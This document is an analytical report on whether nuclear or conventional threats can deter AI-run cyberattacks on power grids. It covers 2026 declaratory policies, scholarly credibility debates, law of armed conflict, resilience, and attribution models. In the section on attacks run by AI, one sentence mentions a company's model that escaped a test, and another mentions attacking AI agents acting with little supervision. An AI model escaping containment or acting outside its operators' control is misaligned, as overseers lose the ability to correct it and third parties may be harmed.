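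The second Trump administration decided not to write a Nuclear Posture Review. Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told senators so on March 3, 2026, and said the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "was very good". Two weeks later another Pentagon official, Robert Kadlec, told a House subcommittee that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead. Liang (2026) reported in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* that the review's main subject was whether the United States had enough weapons, of the right kinds, to face China and Russia at the same time.

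Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed the results on August 5. Correll said that declaratory policy had not changed (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). Neither official seems to have specified which statement of that policy he meant. The most recent formal statement is from 2022, but Colby had praised the 2018 version. Both allow the United States to use nuclear weapons first in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack (Liang, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, 2026), but only the 2018 version names civilian infrastructure. An adversary planning to attack the US grid in late 2026 could not tell from the public record whether the 2018 warning about infrastructure was still in force.

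Plans can also change while the public wording stays the same. The review will inform the employment guidance, in which the president tells the military what nuclear operations to prepare for. By law, Congress must receive a summary of any changes to the guidance 60 days before they take effect. Colby said the Pentagon would not release the review publicly.

Officials have described a search for more limited nuclear options, probably including more tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Colby argued that a president offered only enormous strikes might refuse to order any. The same argument could apply to a blackout, since a large nuclear strike in response would be far out of proportion. But Colby was talking about a regional war, and NBC News reported that the planners had China and Russia in mind. In September, Colby told senators that the aim was to deter or respond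 to "a nuclear contingency", according to testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026). On this evidence, the Pentagon is not building the new options to retaliate against hackers, although a president could use them for that.

Critics doubt that the new weapons would stay within their intended role. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argued that fielding them without rejecting first use signals an intention to use them against an enemy's forces and industry. Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (2026) reported that two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, urged the defense secretary on November 24 to drop the plans. The Pentagon had not published the review, so they were responding to press reports and officials' remarks.

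### Threats of conventional force

The United States has been more open about conventional retaliation. The Obama administration's 2011 International Strategy for Cyberspace reserved the right to use "all necessary means", including military force, in response to hostile acts in cyberspace, though the administration promised to exhaust other options before using force whenever it could. That year, an unnamed military official told the Wall Street Journal that if someone shut down the American power grid, the United States might put a missile down one of the attacker's smokestacks.

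The White House's cyber strategy of March 2026 continues this approach. The administration wrote that it would not confine its responses to cyberspace, but it did not specify which attacks would lead to a military response.

The National Defense Strategy, published that January, gives even less guidance. It commits the Pentagon to "a robust and modern nuclear deterrent" against strategic threats to the country, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Pentagon drafts new nuclear strategy weighing tactical weapons against Russia, China*. In *A national defense strategy that could leave adversaries and allies guessing* (2026), four analysts told Breaking Defense that the document obscured more than it clarified. A person familiar with it replied that some plans for particular countries had been left out deliberately. CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* says the public version is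 normally a short summary of a longer secret strategy, and that it was unclear whether a secret one existed this time.

NATO has said the most about cyberattacks specifically. Under Article 5 of its founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. At their 2014 summit in Wales, the allies agreed that a cyberattack could lead them to invoke Article 5, which they would decide "on a case-by-case basis". In 2021 they added that several smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack, and they repeated this in their 2022 Strategic Concept.

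If NATO invokes Article 5, each ally must take "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force but could be limited to sending engineers and spare transformers. Invoking it requires all members to agree, and an attacker might hope that at least one would doubt the evidence of who was responsible.

Britain and France have given more concrete examples of cyberattacks that could justify force in self-defence. In 2018 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that if a state interfered with a nuclear reactor and caused widespread loss of life, the operation could be an armed attack even if the state had used only computers. The following year the French armed forces ministry gave the example of an infrastructure failure that paralysed whole areas of the country's activity or claimed many victims. These statements describe what the law permits, so each government remains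 free to respond less forcefully.

### Russia, Britain, France and China

In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly said that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". "Aggression" covers much more than nuclear attack, and the five states disagree about how much of it their nuclear weapons should deter.

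Russia's nuclear doctrine bears most clearly on cyberattacks. The revised version that President Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024 lists several conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons, including an adversary's action against critical state or military facilities that would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The 2020 doctrine contained the same condition. It doesn't limit the means, so hacking could qualify, but it protects Russia's ability to retaliate and would not cover an ordinary civilian blackout.

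The revision also lowered the threshold for nuclear use in response to conventional aggression. In 2020 the aggression had to threaten the very existence of the Russian state, whereas since 2024 it has been enough for aggression against Russia or Belarus to pose a critical threat to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. A cyberattack alone probably would not meet this condition, because the clause refers to the use of conventional weapons, but an attack on the grid during an invasion might be treated as part of the aggression.

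Britain says it would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. It is deliberately ambiguous about when it would use them and on what scale. France promises to protect its "vital interests" but declines to define them. In a 2020 speech, President Emmanuel Macron repeated that France might give an aggressor a single nuclear warning to restore deterrence. Neither country has said whether it would respond to a cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons.

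Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. It repeated the pledge in a white paper in November 2025. The pledge rules out a nuclear response even to a cyberattack that disabled every power station in the country, but China could still retaliate with conventional missiles or cyberattacks of its own. American officials are not sure that the pledge will last. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review says that China's growing arsenal might allow it to adopt limited nuclear first use.

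| State or alliance | Document | Year | What could trigger a response | Response left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review | 2010 | "Extreme circumstances", undefined | Nuclear |
| United States | International Strategy for Cyberspace | 2011 | Hostile acts in cyberspace | Diplomatic, economic or military |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review | 2018 | Extreme circumstances, including significant attacks on civilians, infrastructure or nuclear command | Nuclear |
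| United States | Nuclear Posture Review | 2022 | Nuclear attack or a "narrow range" of other strategic-level attacks | Nuclear |
| Russia | Nuclear doctrine | 2024 | Among others, action against critical facilities that disrupts a nuclear response | Nuclear |
| Britain | Integrated Review | 2021 | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including defence of NATO allies | Nuclear |
| France | Presidential speech | 2020 | Threat to vital interests, undefined | Nuclear, possibly a single warning first |
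| China | Arms control white paper | 2025 | Nuclear attack only | Nuclear, with conventional force not excluded |
| NATO | Strategic Concept | 2022 | One or more cyberattacks that amount to an armed attack | Whatever each ally considers necessary, including force |

### Countries that nuclear threats cannot cover

A negative security assurance is a nuclear-armed state's promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. Since 2010, the United States has promised not to use or threaten to use them against any non-nuclear member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that keeps its obligations under the treaty. The promise covers most countries. If one of them used AI agents to black out Texas, the United States could bomb its air bases, but even threatening a nuclear strike would break the promise. Britain and France have given similar assurances, and China has given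 one without conditions.

The American nuclear threat can apply to Russia, China, North Korea and a few other states. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring North Korea from rapid strategic attacks in East Asia that stop short of nuclear use.

Iran, the leading suspect in many of the 2026 attacks on utilities, is a more awkward case. The assurance does not protect a state that violates its non-proliferation obligations, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found in June 2025 that Iran was doing so, so the assurance does not rule out a nuclear threat against it. But the Biden administration wrote in 2022 that the United States relied on "non-nuclear overmatch" to deter Iranian aggression in the region as long as Iran had no nuclear weapons.

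In 2010 the Obama administration reserved the right to adjust the US assurance if biological weapons became more dangerous. Lewis points out that in 2018 the Trump administration extended this reservation to the "evolution and proliferation" of all technologies for non-nuclear strategic attack. The 2022 US declaratory policy has no such reservation. Britain already had one in 2010 for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and in 2021 it added "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact".

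These reservations would matter if AI enabled many more countries to shut down a grid. A government that considered AI agents a strategic attack technology could use the 2018 wording to withdraw the assurance from some non-nuclear states. That would extend the nuclear threat to more potential attackers but also weaken a promise that helps persuade countries not to build nuclear weapons. No American or British official appears to have proposed doing this.

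The assurances concern states, not criminal gangs or terrorist groups, and the declarations give little guidance on how a nuclear or conventional threat would apply to a group whose members live in a country that did not help them.

### Attacks run by AI

None of these nuclear or alliance declarations sets a separate rule for an attack run by AI. Where nuclear policies mention AI, they deal with a state's control over its own weapons. In the 2022 NPR, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain made a similar commitment the same year, and in its 2025 white paper China called for all relevant weapons systems to remain under human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Engaging the Younger Generations*. These commitments reduce the danger that a machine will start a nuclear war, but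 they don't specify how a government would respond if an attacker's AI agents shut down a city's water supply.

This gap is unimportant for most attacks. A government that judges an attack by its effects has no reason to treat a blackout differently because software chose which circuit breakers to open. If a foreign leader ordered the operation, existing threats apply no better or worse than they would to an attack carried out by people.

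These declarations are harder to apply to an attack that nobody ordered. The Pentagon wrote in 2018 that adversaries must understand that the United States can identify them and hold them accountable for aggression. That warning assumes an adversary who decided to act. If a state's AI weapon spread beyond its intended target, or a company's model escaped a test as OpenAI's did, officials would have to decide whether carelessness counts as aggression, and states cannot tell from the declarations what they would risk by being careless.

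NATO's statement on cumulative attacks is the only one in the table that directly addresses a campaign of small disruptions, which AI agents could carry out by the hundred. The allies have not said how many attacks would be enough to trigger a response, over what period, or how they would count attacks they could not all trace to the same state.

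## Arguments over whether the threat is believable

Official threats can deter attackers only if they think the government might act on them. Scholars were arguing about such threats long before AI could run an intrusion. Sagan (2000), in *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats*, examined American hints that a chemical or biological attack might bring nuclear retaliation. He lists five things that affect whether an adversary believes such a threat: how vital the interests at stake are, what the adversary could do in return, the leader's general reputation, how legitimate the response would seem, and what the leader would lose by not following through. An adversary can estimate the first four before anyone issues a threat. In Sagan's view, the threat itself changes only the fifth, by giving the leader more to lose by backing down.

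### A nuclear response to a blackout

The usual objection is that nuclear retaliation would be far out of proportion to the attack. Perkovich (2018), in *Really?*, starts from the premise that nuclear war would do the United States far more damage than any conceivable cyberattack. He also assumes that Russia and China, the states most likely to be able to disable much of the American grid, would answer a nuclear strike with nuclear weapons. A president who retaliated would therefore make the country's losses much worse, and an attacker who reasons the same way will expect the president to hold back.

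Perkovich asks readers to imagine that Russian hackers had cut off all of Ukraine's electricity for weeks and that Ukraine had nuclear weapons. He doubts that any sane person in Washington would have advised Ukraine to use them. His American example is Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, when power and water were out for long periods. A nuclear exchange could leave the mainland in that condition "minus all the people, buildings and wildlife".

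Lewis adds practical reasons to expect a president to hesitate before retaliating. After a cyberattack that crippled American nuclear forces, the president might not know which weapons still worked. If the attack failed, nobody would have died, even though the attacker had clearly meant to disarm the country. The evidence that Moscow or Beijing was responsible might be good but not conclusive.

In the 2018 *Policy Roundtable* that Gavin introduced, the nuclear policy analyst James Acton describes an attack with no casualties. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles, but they also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. Russia or China might disable the satellites simply to stop losing a conventional war. If the president had threatened nuclear retaliation for this, he would have to either do nothing, which would weaken his other nuclear threats, or retaliate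 and risk a war that could kill hundreds of millions.

The best defence of the nuclear threat came from Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, when he was an analyst at the research organization CNA. In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended keeping nuclear weapons as the ultimate response to an "existential" cyberattack. Two former officials, Richard Clarke and Steve Andreasen, objected, and Colby answered them in *Cyberwar and the Nuclear Option*, published in The National Interest. He agreed that a nuclear response would be grossly disproportionate to most cyberattacks, but the Board had in mind attacks that made planes fall from the sky, shut off water and power, left food to rot and killed many people. Colby rejected the premise that attacks like these would do much less damage than a nuclear strike.

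He also argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation matters even if nobody attacks. If China knew that the United States would never consider a nuclear response, it could use the prospect of a massive cyberattack to coerce Washington during a dispute in the South China Sea.

Colby's defence covers only a very extreme case. Van de Velde (2023), in *Cyber Deterrence Is Dead! Long Live "Integrated Deterrence"!*, supports military threats against cyberattacks but holds that the effects of a cyberattack will never equal those of a nuclear weapon. Even if he is wrong, Perkovich's second premise still applies. A nuclear strike after a cyberattack would not restore the power, and it would expose whatever was left of the retaliating country to nuclear attack.

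### Small chances and limited strikes

Retaliation for a nuclear attack also comes too late to save anyone, yet most governments take that threat seriously. Leaders may retaliate out of anger or fear, and an attacker who put the chance of nuclear retaliation at one in a thousand might still not risk it for a few days of disruption.

This reply is strong, but Sagan points out that uncertainty deters attackers only if they judge the likely consequences too severe. Sagan also argues that critics of nuclear threats are inconsistent, because they dismiss the threats as unbelievable, yet many also say explicit threats are unnecessary because nobody can be sure what a nuclear power will do. If that doubt deters attackers, it does so whether or not the government publishes a warning, so the warning's effect is only the deterrence it adds.

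The best historical evidence on deliberate vagueness comes from the 1991 Gulf War, and it is inconclusive. President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" for using chemical or biological weapons, destroying Kuwait's oil installations or carrying out terrorist attacks on the coalition. Bush had privately decided against nuclear retaliation. Iraq did not use its chemical or biological weapons, and Iraqi officials later said that fear of American nuclear weapons was the reason. Sagan distrusts their account because Iraq could win sympathy by posing as the victim of nuclear threats. He also argues that Saddam would rather have claimed to be sparing his people than admit that he feared being overthrown, which the Americans had threatened much more explicitly than nuclear retaliation. Despite Bush's warning, Iraq also set fire to the oil fields and ordered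 terrorist attacks.

A second way to make the threat believable is to plan a smaller strike, as Colby suggested years before he argued for limited nuclear options at the Pentagon. But the president could not control how Russia or China responded. In the roundtable, Vipin Narang warned that using nuclear weapons to deter more and lesser forms of aggression creates real risks of nuclear escalation. Limited options make the threat more believable because they make nuclear use more likely, so it is misleading to count the added credibility as a benefit without also counting the added risk.

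Another of Perkovich's objections applies even if adversaries believe the threat. In 2018 he judged American conventional and cyber forces, combined, to be stronger than those of any adversary. The United States therefore has the most to gain from keeping a war non-nuclear. If it justifies using nuclear weapons first in response to a cyberattack, other countries will feel freer to do the same. He concludes that a state with superior conventional and cyber forces should raise the threshold for nuclear use. By the same reasoning, a weaker state such as North Korea has an interest in keeping its threshold low.

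Colby answers that a massive cyberattack might disable the conventional forces on which this advantage depends. The National Defense University has warned that cyber vulnerabilities in weapons weaken conventional deterrence. But that is at least as good a reason to repair the weapons as to threaten nuclear retaliation, and the Defense Science Board itself proposed taking some forces off the network. Perkovich's conclusion is more vulnerable to a change in the military balance. The Pentagon now worries about facing China and Russia at the same time. If the United States could not win such a war with conventional forces, it would have less reason to raise the nuclear threshold.

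### Staying below the line

An attacker who fully believes the threat may still attack if it can keep the damage below the level that would trigger retaliation. Sagan counts this among the ways a credible threat can fail against a rational opponent. In the European Leadership Network's *The unintended consequences of deterring cyber attacks through nuclear weapons* (2025), Verena Jackson applies the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that when nuclear weapons make a major war too dangerous, adversaries feel safer in smaller conflicts. She expects attackers to assume, correctly, that the threshold for nuclear retaliation is high, and to attack more often below it.

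If a government states clearly how much damage would trigger retaliation, an attacker knows how much it can do without provoking a response. If the government leaves the threshold vague, an attacker can look for it with a series of small attacks, such as a ten-minute outage in one town followed by an hour-long outage in the next.

Defenders of vagueness reply that it leaves no zone in which an attacker can feel safe, so a cautious one will stay well back. Attackers also have trouble controlling the damage. As Nye explains, they may not fully understand the network they are in, and they cannot be certain how long the effects will last or how far they will spread. A hacker who intends a two-hour outage might cause one that lasts two weeks. The victim may not know whether a minor outage was a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during spying.

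A vague threat of retaliation probably works best before anyone has tested it. Each unanswered attack helps the attacker learn which attacks will draw retaliation, and Van de Velde warns that it also makes that kind of attack somewhat more accepted internationally. AI agents make such probing easier. They could also make it less predictable if they act with little supervision in networks that nobody on the attacking side understands.

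### The commitment trap

Sagan's best-known objection is that a president who threatens nuclear retaliation may feel bound to carry it out, which he calls the "commitment trap". The threat stakes the country's reputation on retaliating. Some attacks will happen anyway, and the president will then feel pressure to retaliate even if doing so would otherwise seem unwise. This pressure makes the threat more believable, but it also makes nuclear use more likely if the threat fails.

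A threat of nuclear retaliation can make an attack less likely but nuclear use more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that without a threat there is a 10 percent chance of a devastating attack and a 2 percent chance that the president would respond to one with nuclear weapons. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.2 percent. If a threat halves the chance of attack to 5 percent but raises the chance of a nuclear response to 10 percent, the overall chance of nuclear use rises to 0.5 percent. A threat makes nuclear use less likely only if it reduces the chance of attack by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a nuclear response.

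Sagan's main historical example is the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1962 President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After learning of the missiles, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." He felt he had to act because of his earlier warning.

Leaving the threat vague may not prevent this, because officials have trouble staying vague. In 1998 the head of US Strategic Command told reporters that nuclear weapons "will be used" against rogue states that used weapons of mass destruction. His statement went beyond official policy, but newspapers printed it, and such remarks can commit a president who never approved them. The conflicting statements about cyberattacks in early 2018 created a similar risk.

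In 2021, after a criminal gang's attack had shut down most of the Colonial fuel pipeline, Sagan and the legal scholar Allen Weiner applied the argument to infrastructure in a Washington Post article, *The U.S. says it can answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. That's lunacy*. They wrote that if Russia, China or North Korea appeared to have shut down the grid in major American cities, the military would offer the president a nuclear option. The trap is especially dangerous in cyberspace because the suspect may be innocent. Sagan feared that one country might stage a biological attack so that the United States would blame another, and planting false evidence is much easier in a cyberattack than in a biological one.

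The Gulf War provides a partial reply. Iraq burned the oil fields despite Bush's warning, but Bush did not use nuclear weapons or overthrow Saddam. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, although his staff had drafted a speech announcing an attack. Leaders evidently feel pressure to act but keep some freedom to decide how. Colby similarly says that his proposed policy would not oblige a president to use nuclear weapons. He thinks ruling them out is dangerous too, because a president facing a catastrophic attack might have to consider them after publicly promising not to use them.

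The commitment trap also conflicts with the argument from disproportion. If nobody believes that the United States would use nuclear weapons over a blackout, a president loses little reputation by not using them. If a president would face strong pressure to use them, adversaries have some reason to believe the threat. A critic can combine the two arguments only by claiming that the threat is too weak to deter many attackers but strong enough to constrain a president. That is possible but harder to show. Researchers have since tested part of Sagan's claim in a survey experiment.

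### Legal limits on retaliation

Legitimacy is one of Sagan's five components. A threat is less believable if most countries would consider the response illegal, because such a response would be harder to carry out. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Jackson writes that even if a cyberattack is destructive enough to count as an armed attack, the victim must show that a state was responsible, either through its own agencies or through proxies under its effective control. This requires stronger evidence than a public accusation does.

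Three further limits apply to the response. Necessity allows the victim to use force only if force is needed to stop the attack or prevent more. Proportionality limits how much force the victim may use for that purpose. It also requires the victim to weigh the expected military advantage of striking a target against the harm to civilians. Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians.

A nuclear response to a blackout would be very hard to justify under these conditions. Perkovich finds it hard to imagine one that was necessary and proportionate and avoided unnecessary suffering, because nuclear weapons cause radiation sickness and birth defects. Jackson thinks the law might allow a nuclear response only in exceptional cases, and notes that lawyers dispute whether even the threat could comply with the Charter. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice similarly found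 that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide about an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Colby's existential attack might be such a case, but a regional blackout would not.

A conventional strike can meet the conditions more easily. Firing a missile at the military unit running the operation would target soldiers rather than civilians and might stop the attack. Bombing a power station in revenge is harder to justify, because hospitals and homes would lose electricity too. If investigators took two months to identify the attacker and power had long been restored, the government would have to show that a strike would prevent further attacks, because punishment alone is not a lawful purpose.

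American officials have sometimes relied on another doctrine, "belligerent reprisal". According to Sagan, it allows a state to break one agreement after an opponent has broken another, if the response is proportionate and necessary to stop the violation. In 1996 the Clinton administration used the doctrine to preserve the option of a nuclear response against African states that had joined a nuclear-weapon-free zone, in case one of them used weapons of mass destruction. A later administration could apply the same reasoning to a cyberattack, but it would still have to explain how a nuclear strike was proportionate.

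Deterrence by punishment is hard to reconcile with these rules. Van de Velde points out that the punishment has to outweigh what the attacker gained, or the attacks will continue, while the law allows no extra force to teach the attacker a lesson. He proposes a response slightly greater than the original act but still proportionate, which leaves a government little room for error.

A government might ignore the law after a disaster, so an attacker cannot count on legal limits to protect it. The law can also make retaliation more believable. In 2015 a group of UN experts proposed limits on cyberattacks against certain civilian targets, and the leaders of the G20 endorsed their report. If a state breaks such a norm by attacking a power grid, the victim can more easily win support for a response. *Deterring Strategic Cyberattack* suggests that existing rules limiting harm to civilians may themselves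 discourage some attackers.

### Why conventional threats are easier to believe

The disproportion argument is much weaker against a threat of airstrikes. A government can roughly match a conventional strike to the damage it has suffered, and the strike would not end the tradition of nuclear non-use that goes back to 1945. Sagan wanted the United States to replace its hints of nuclear retaliation with a stronger commitment to prompt and devastating conventional retaliation. The Gulf War is at least as good evidence for conventional threats as for nuclear ones, because Secretary of State James Baker had told the Iraqis plainly that the United States would remove their regime if they used chemical or biological weapons.

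Van de Velde expects the United States to retaliate severely, by cyber or physical means, against any state that shut down critical American infrastructure in peacetime. He thinks it would most likely shut down the attacker's own grid, and use sanctions and other means mainly for smaller offences. If he is right, the most believable threat against a state planning to cause a blackout may be to black out that state in return. But that would be deterrence within cyberspace, and cutting off civilians' electricity would raise the legal problems again.

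Several of the objections to nuclear threats also apply to conventional ones. The attacker may hope to stay anonymous or keep the damage below the threshold, and a president who has promised airstrikes can fall into a commitment trap too, though a less dangerous one. Conventional threats are also less believable against Russia or China, which could answer with nuclear weapons. Colby adds that conventional retaliation might not do enough damage to outweigh the advantage of crippling the United States during a war.

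### Disagreement about deterrence itself

Some scholars think the debate concentrates too much on threats. Lindsay and Gartzke distinguish "winning", which means getting one's way, by force if necessary, from "warning", which means making one's intentions clear enough to avoid a fight. The best means for one may be poor for the other, a point they sum up in their later book, *Elements of Deterrence*, as "all good things do not go together". Aircraft are very effective against an army in the open, but they show little commitment because a government can easily withdraw them. Ground troops are slower and may suffer more casualties, but they show more commitment because they cannot easily get out of the way, as in West Berlin.

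Weapons range from nuclear weapons, which are useful mostly for warning, to cyber operations, which are useful mostly for winning because they lose their value once revealed. A threat to answer a blackout with airstrikes is also a fairly weak warning, because a government isn't committed to anything until it launches the missiles or bombers.

Nye would judge cyber deterrence by whether it reduces attacks, because many cyberattacks are more like crime, which governments discourage without expecting to eliminate. The United States, by contrast, has sought to prevent nuclear attacks completely. Nye counts economic ties and norms as means of dissuasion, along with punishment and denial. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that his government would not steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Sceptics said some of the theft continued.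 The case suggests that a threat to retaliate outside cyberspace can at least change what a major power promises, though it involved neither military force nor infrastructure.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett's *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017) argues that deterrence is the wrong strategy for cyberspace and proposes persistent engagement, or constant friction with adversaries, instead. They reason that deterrence succeeds only when nothing happens, but cyberspace is "an environment of constant action", as Harknett put it in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017).

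This argument is persuasive for spying and theft, which happen every day. It is less persuasive for attacks that destroy a grid or kill many people, which are rare enough that preventing them all is a sensible goal. Advocates of persistent engagement make an exception for such attacks, so they disagree with Nye less than the title implies. Nye argued in The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* that persistent engagement can reinforce deterrence by raising an adversary's costs.

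### Denial and resilience instead

Most critics of the nuclear threat would rather rely on denial, which means limiting the damage an attack can do. Denial does not depend on identifying the attacker, and measures such as stocking spare transformers cannot start a war by mistake.

Acton applied this to the satellites that the 2018 nuclear threat was meant to protect. The United States was going to depend on only six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces. He proposed putting 20 or 30 small sensors on satellites built for other purposes. Each would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but an enemy would have to disable many of them to blind the country.

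Van de Velde answers that denial alone is impossible. Defenders have to find secret intrusions designed for their networks, and he compares relying on these defenders to relying on air defences to stop every bomber from everywhere. Fischerkeller and Harknett, in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, likewise call the protection of infrastructure essential but insufficient. These are good objections to a strategy of keeping every intruder out, but they are weaker against resilience, which means keeping services running or restoring them quickly after an intruder gets in. Nye suggests that Japan might have judged the attack on Pearl Harbor differently if it had understood how well the United States could recover.

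AI helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic offered $100 million in credits to the US government and more than 150 companies to test their systems with Claude Mythos. But owners still have to fix the flaws. The United States has more than 7,000 power plants, and private companies own most of its critical infrastructure. A utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to repair a controller, or may lack the money to replace it, while an attacker can use the same flaw immediately.

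Utilities are also putting AI into their own operations. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to attacks they still struggle to contain. They expect AI to replace some staff and leave people fewer chances to step in when something goes wrong. Having enough people who know how to run the plant by hand is one of the best forms of resilience, and this would weaken it.

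AI probably makes it harder to keep attackers out of poorly funded utilities and easier to protect well-funded ones. It has much less effect on the value of spare transformers, backup generators and trained crews, which help no matter how the attacker got in. These measures are expensive, but they work even if the attacker doubts every military threat.

Resilience also makes a military response easier to manage. Andrew Faulhaber, who wrote the CSIS article, argues that a country that can get through the first days of an attack gains time to decide how to respond. If hospitals have power for two weeks instead of two days, investigators have more time to identify the attacker, and the president is under less pressure to retaliate against the first suspect.

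## Models of retaliation when the attacker is uncertain

Most of the dispute over credibility concerns what a president would do to a known attacker. After a cyberattack on a power grid, a government may have several suspects and evidence that could be wrong. Game theorists have worked out how this uncertainty should affect both sides if each acts in its own interest. Nobody has measured most of the quantities in their models, so the models can't predict how often attacks will happen. They are more useful for checking whether a policy, such as better forensics or a harsher threat, would have the effect its supporters expect.

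### When a harsher threat deters less

A threat deters a calculating attacker if

chance that the victim identifies the attacker × chance that it then retaliates × harm from retaliation > attacker's gain.

Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units from causing a blackout and expects the victim to identify it 60 percent of the time. Airstrikes would do the attacker 100 units of harm, and it thinks the victim would launch them half the time after identifying it. The expected harm is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100, or 30 units, which is more than the gain, so the threat deters the attack. A nuclear strike would do 10,000 units of harm, but the attacker thinks the victim would launch one only one time in a thousand after identifying it. Although the harm is 100 times greater, the attacker considers it 500 times less likely, so the expected harm falls to 0.6 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 6 units, and the threat does not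 deter the attack.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the attacker put the chance of nuclear retaliation at one in 500, the expected cost would be 12 units and the nuclear threat would also deter the attack. No government can measure an adversary's fears that finely. The example also assumes that the government relies on only one of the two threats. If it might use either weapon, the attacker's expected cost is about 36 units. The calculation is a reason not to replace a believable conventional threat with a nuclear one, but it does not show that having both deters less.

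The chance of retaliation also depends on who has to approve it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models alliances whose members vote on whether to retaliate. The attacker in this model keeps its gain only if no retaliation follows, so it is slightly easier to deter than the attacker in the inequality above. For example, four allies might each have an 80 percent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 10 percent chance after a false alarm. Requiring three votes instead of all four raises the chance that they retaliate after a real attack from 41 percent to 82 percent, and after a false alarm from 0.01 percent to 0.37 percent.

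In simulations of four-member alliances, Aambø found that majority rule usually gave the best balance between failing to retaliate and retaliating by mistake. NATO needs unanimity to invoke Article 5, so by this reasoning its collective threat is weaker than the resolve of its individual members suggests. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because NATO members share intelligence and persuade one another, whereas Aambø assumes that allies vote independently. Any member can also respond alone.

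### How sure the victim has to be

The victim has its own calculation to make. Let G be what it gains by punishing the guilty state, for instance by stopping further attacks, and let L be what it loses by striking an innocent one. If q is its confidence that a suspect is guilty, retaliation brings an expected gain of q × G and an expected loss of (1 − q) × L. The gain is larger when

q > L / (L + G).

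The victim needs to be more certain who attacked when retaliating against the wrong suspect would be worse. The table applies this rule to three responses, using illustrative values for how bad a mistake would be. It assumes two suspects who seemed equally likely at first, and evidence that points to the right one either 80 or 60 percent of the time.

| Response | Cost of striking an innocent state | Confidence needed | Justified at 80 percent? | Justified at 60 percent? |
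|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | L = G | More than 50 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Airstrike | L = 3G | More than 75 percent | Yes | No |
| Nuclear strike | L = 99G | More than 99 percent | No | No |

More evidence helps, but the confidence needed for nuclear retaliation is hard to reach. Evidence that is right 80 percent of the time favours the suspect it points to by four to one. If three such pieces agree, the odds are 64 to one, or only 98.5 percent confidence, and a fourth raises this to 99.6 percent. These figures assume that errors in the evidence are independent, but an intruder who plants a false trail may corrupt several pieces at once.

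Confidence also depends on whom the victim suspected beforehand. Suppose the victim thought state A was three times as likely as state B to attack, and its evidence is right 80 percent of the time. If the evidence points to A, the victim becomes 92 percent sure that A did it. If the evidence points to B, the victim is only 57 percent sure that B did it, which is too little for an airstrike. A's bad reputation therefore makes it safer for B to attack.

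### Why one aggressive state emboldens the others

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this effect with one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker has an opportunity to attack at a time, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain from attacking. The defender then sees a signal, which represents all its evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was behind it, such as server locations and coding style.

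The signal can lead the defender to miss an attack, see one where there was none, or blame the wrong party. Iran missed the Stuxnet attack for more than a year, while its engineers blamed faulty parts for the damage to its centrifuges. In 1998 the Pentagon at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks by three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate.

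The defender in the model again retaliates when its confidence exceeds L/(L+G). Each attacker compares its gain with how much attacking raises its risk of punishment. This corrects the simple inequality, which counted only the risk after an attack. If a state has a 50 percent chance of being punished when it attacks and, because of false alarms, a 20 percent chance when it does nothing, attacking adds only 30 percentage points of risk. Mistaken retaliation therefore weakens deterrence as well as harming the innocent.

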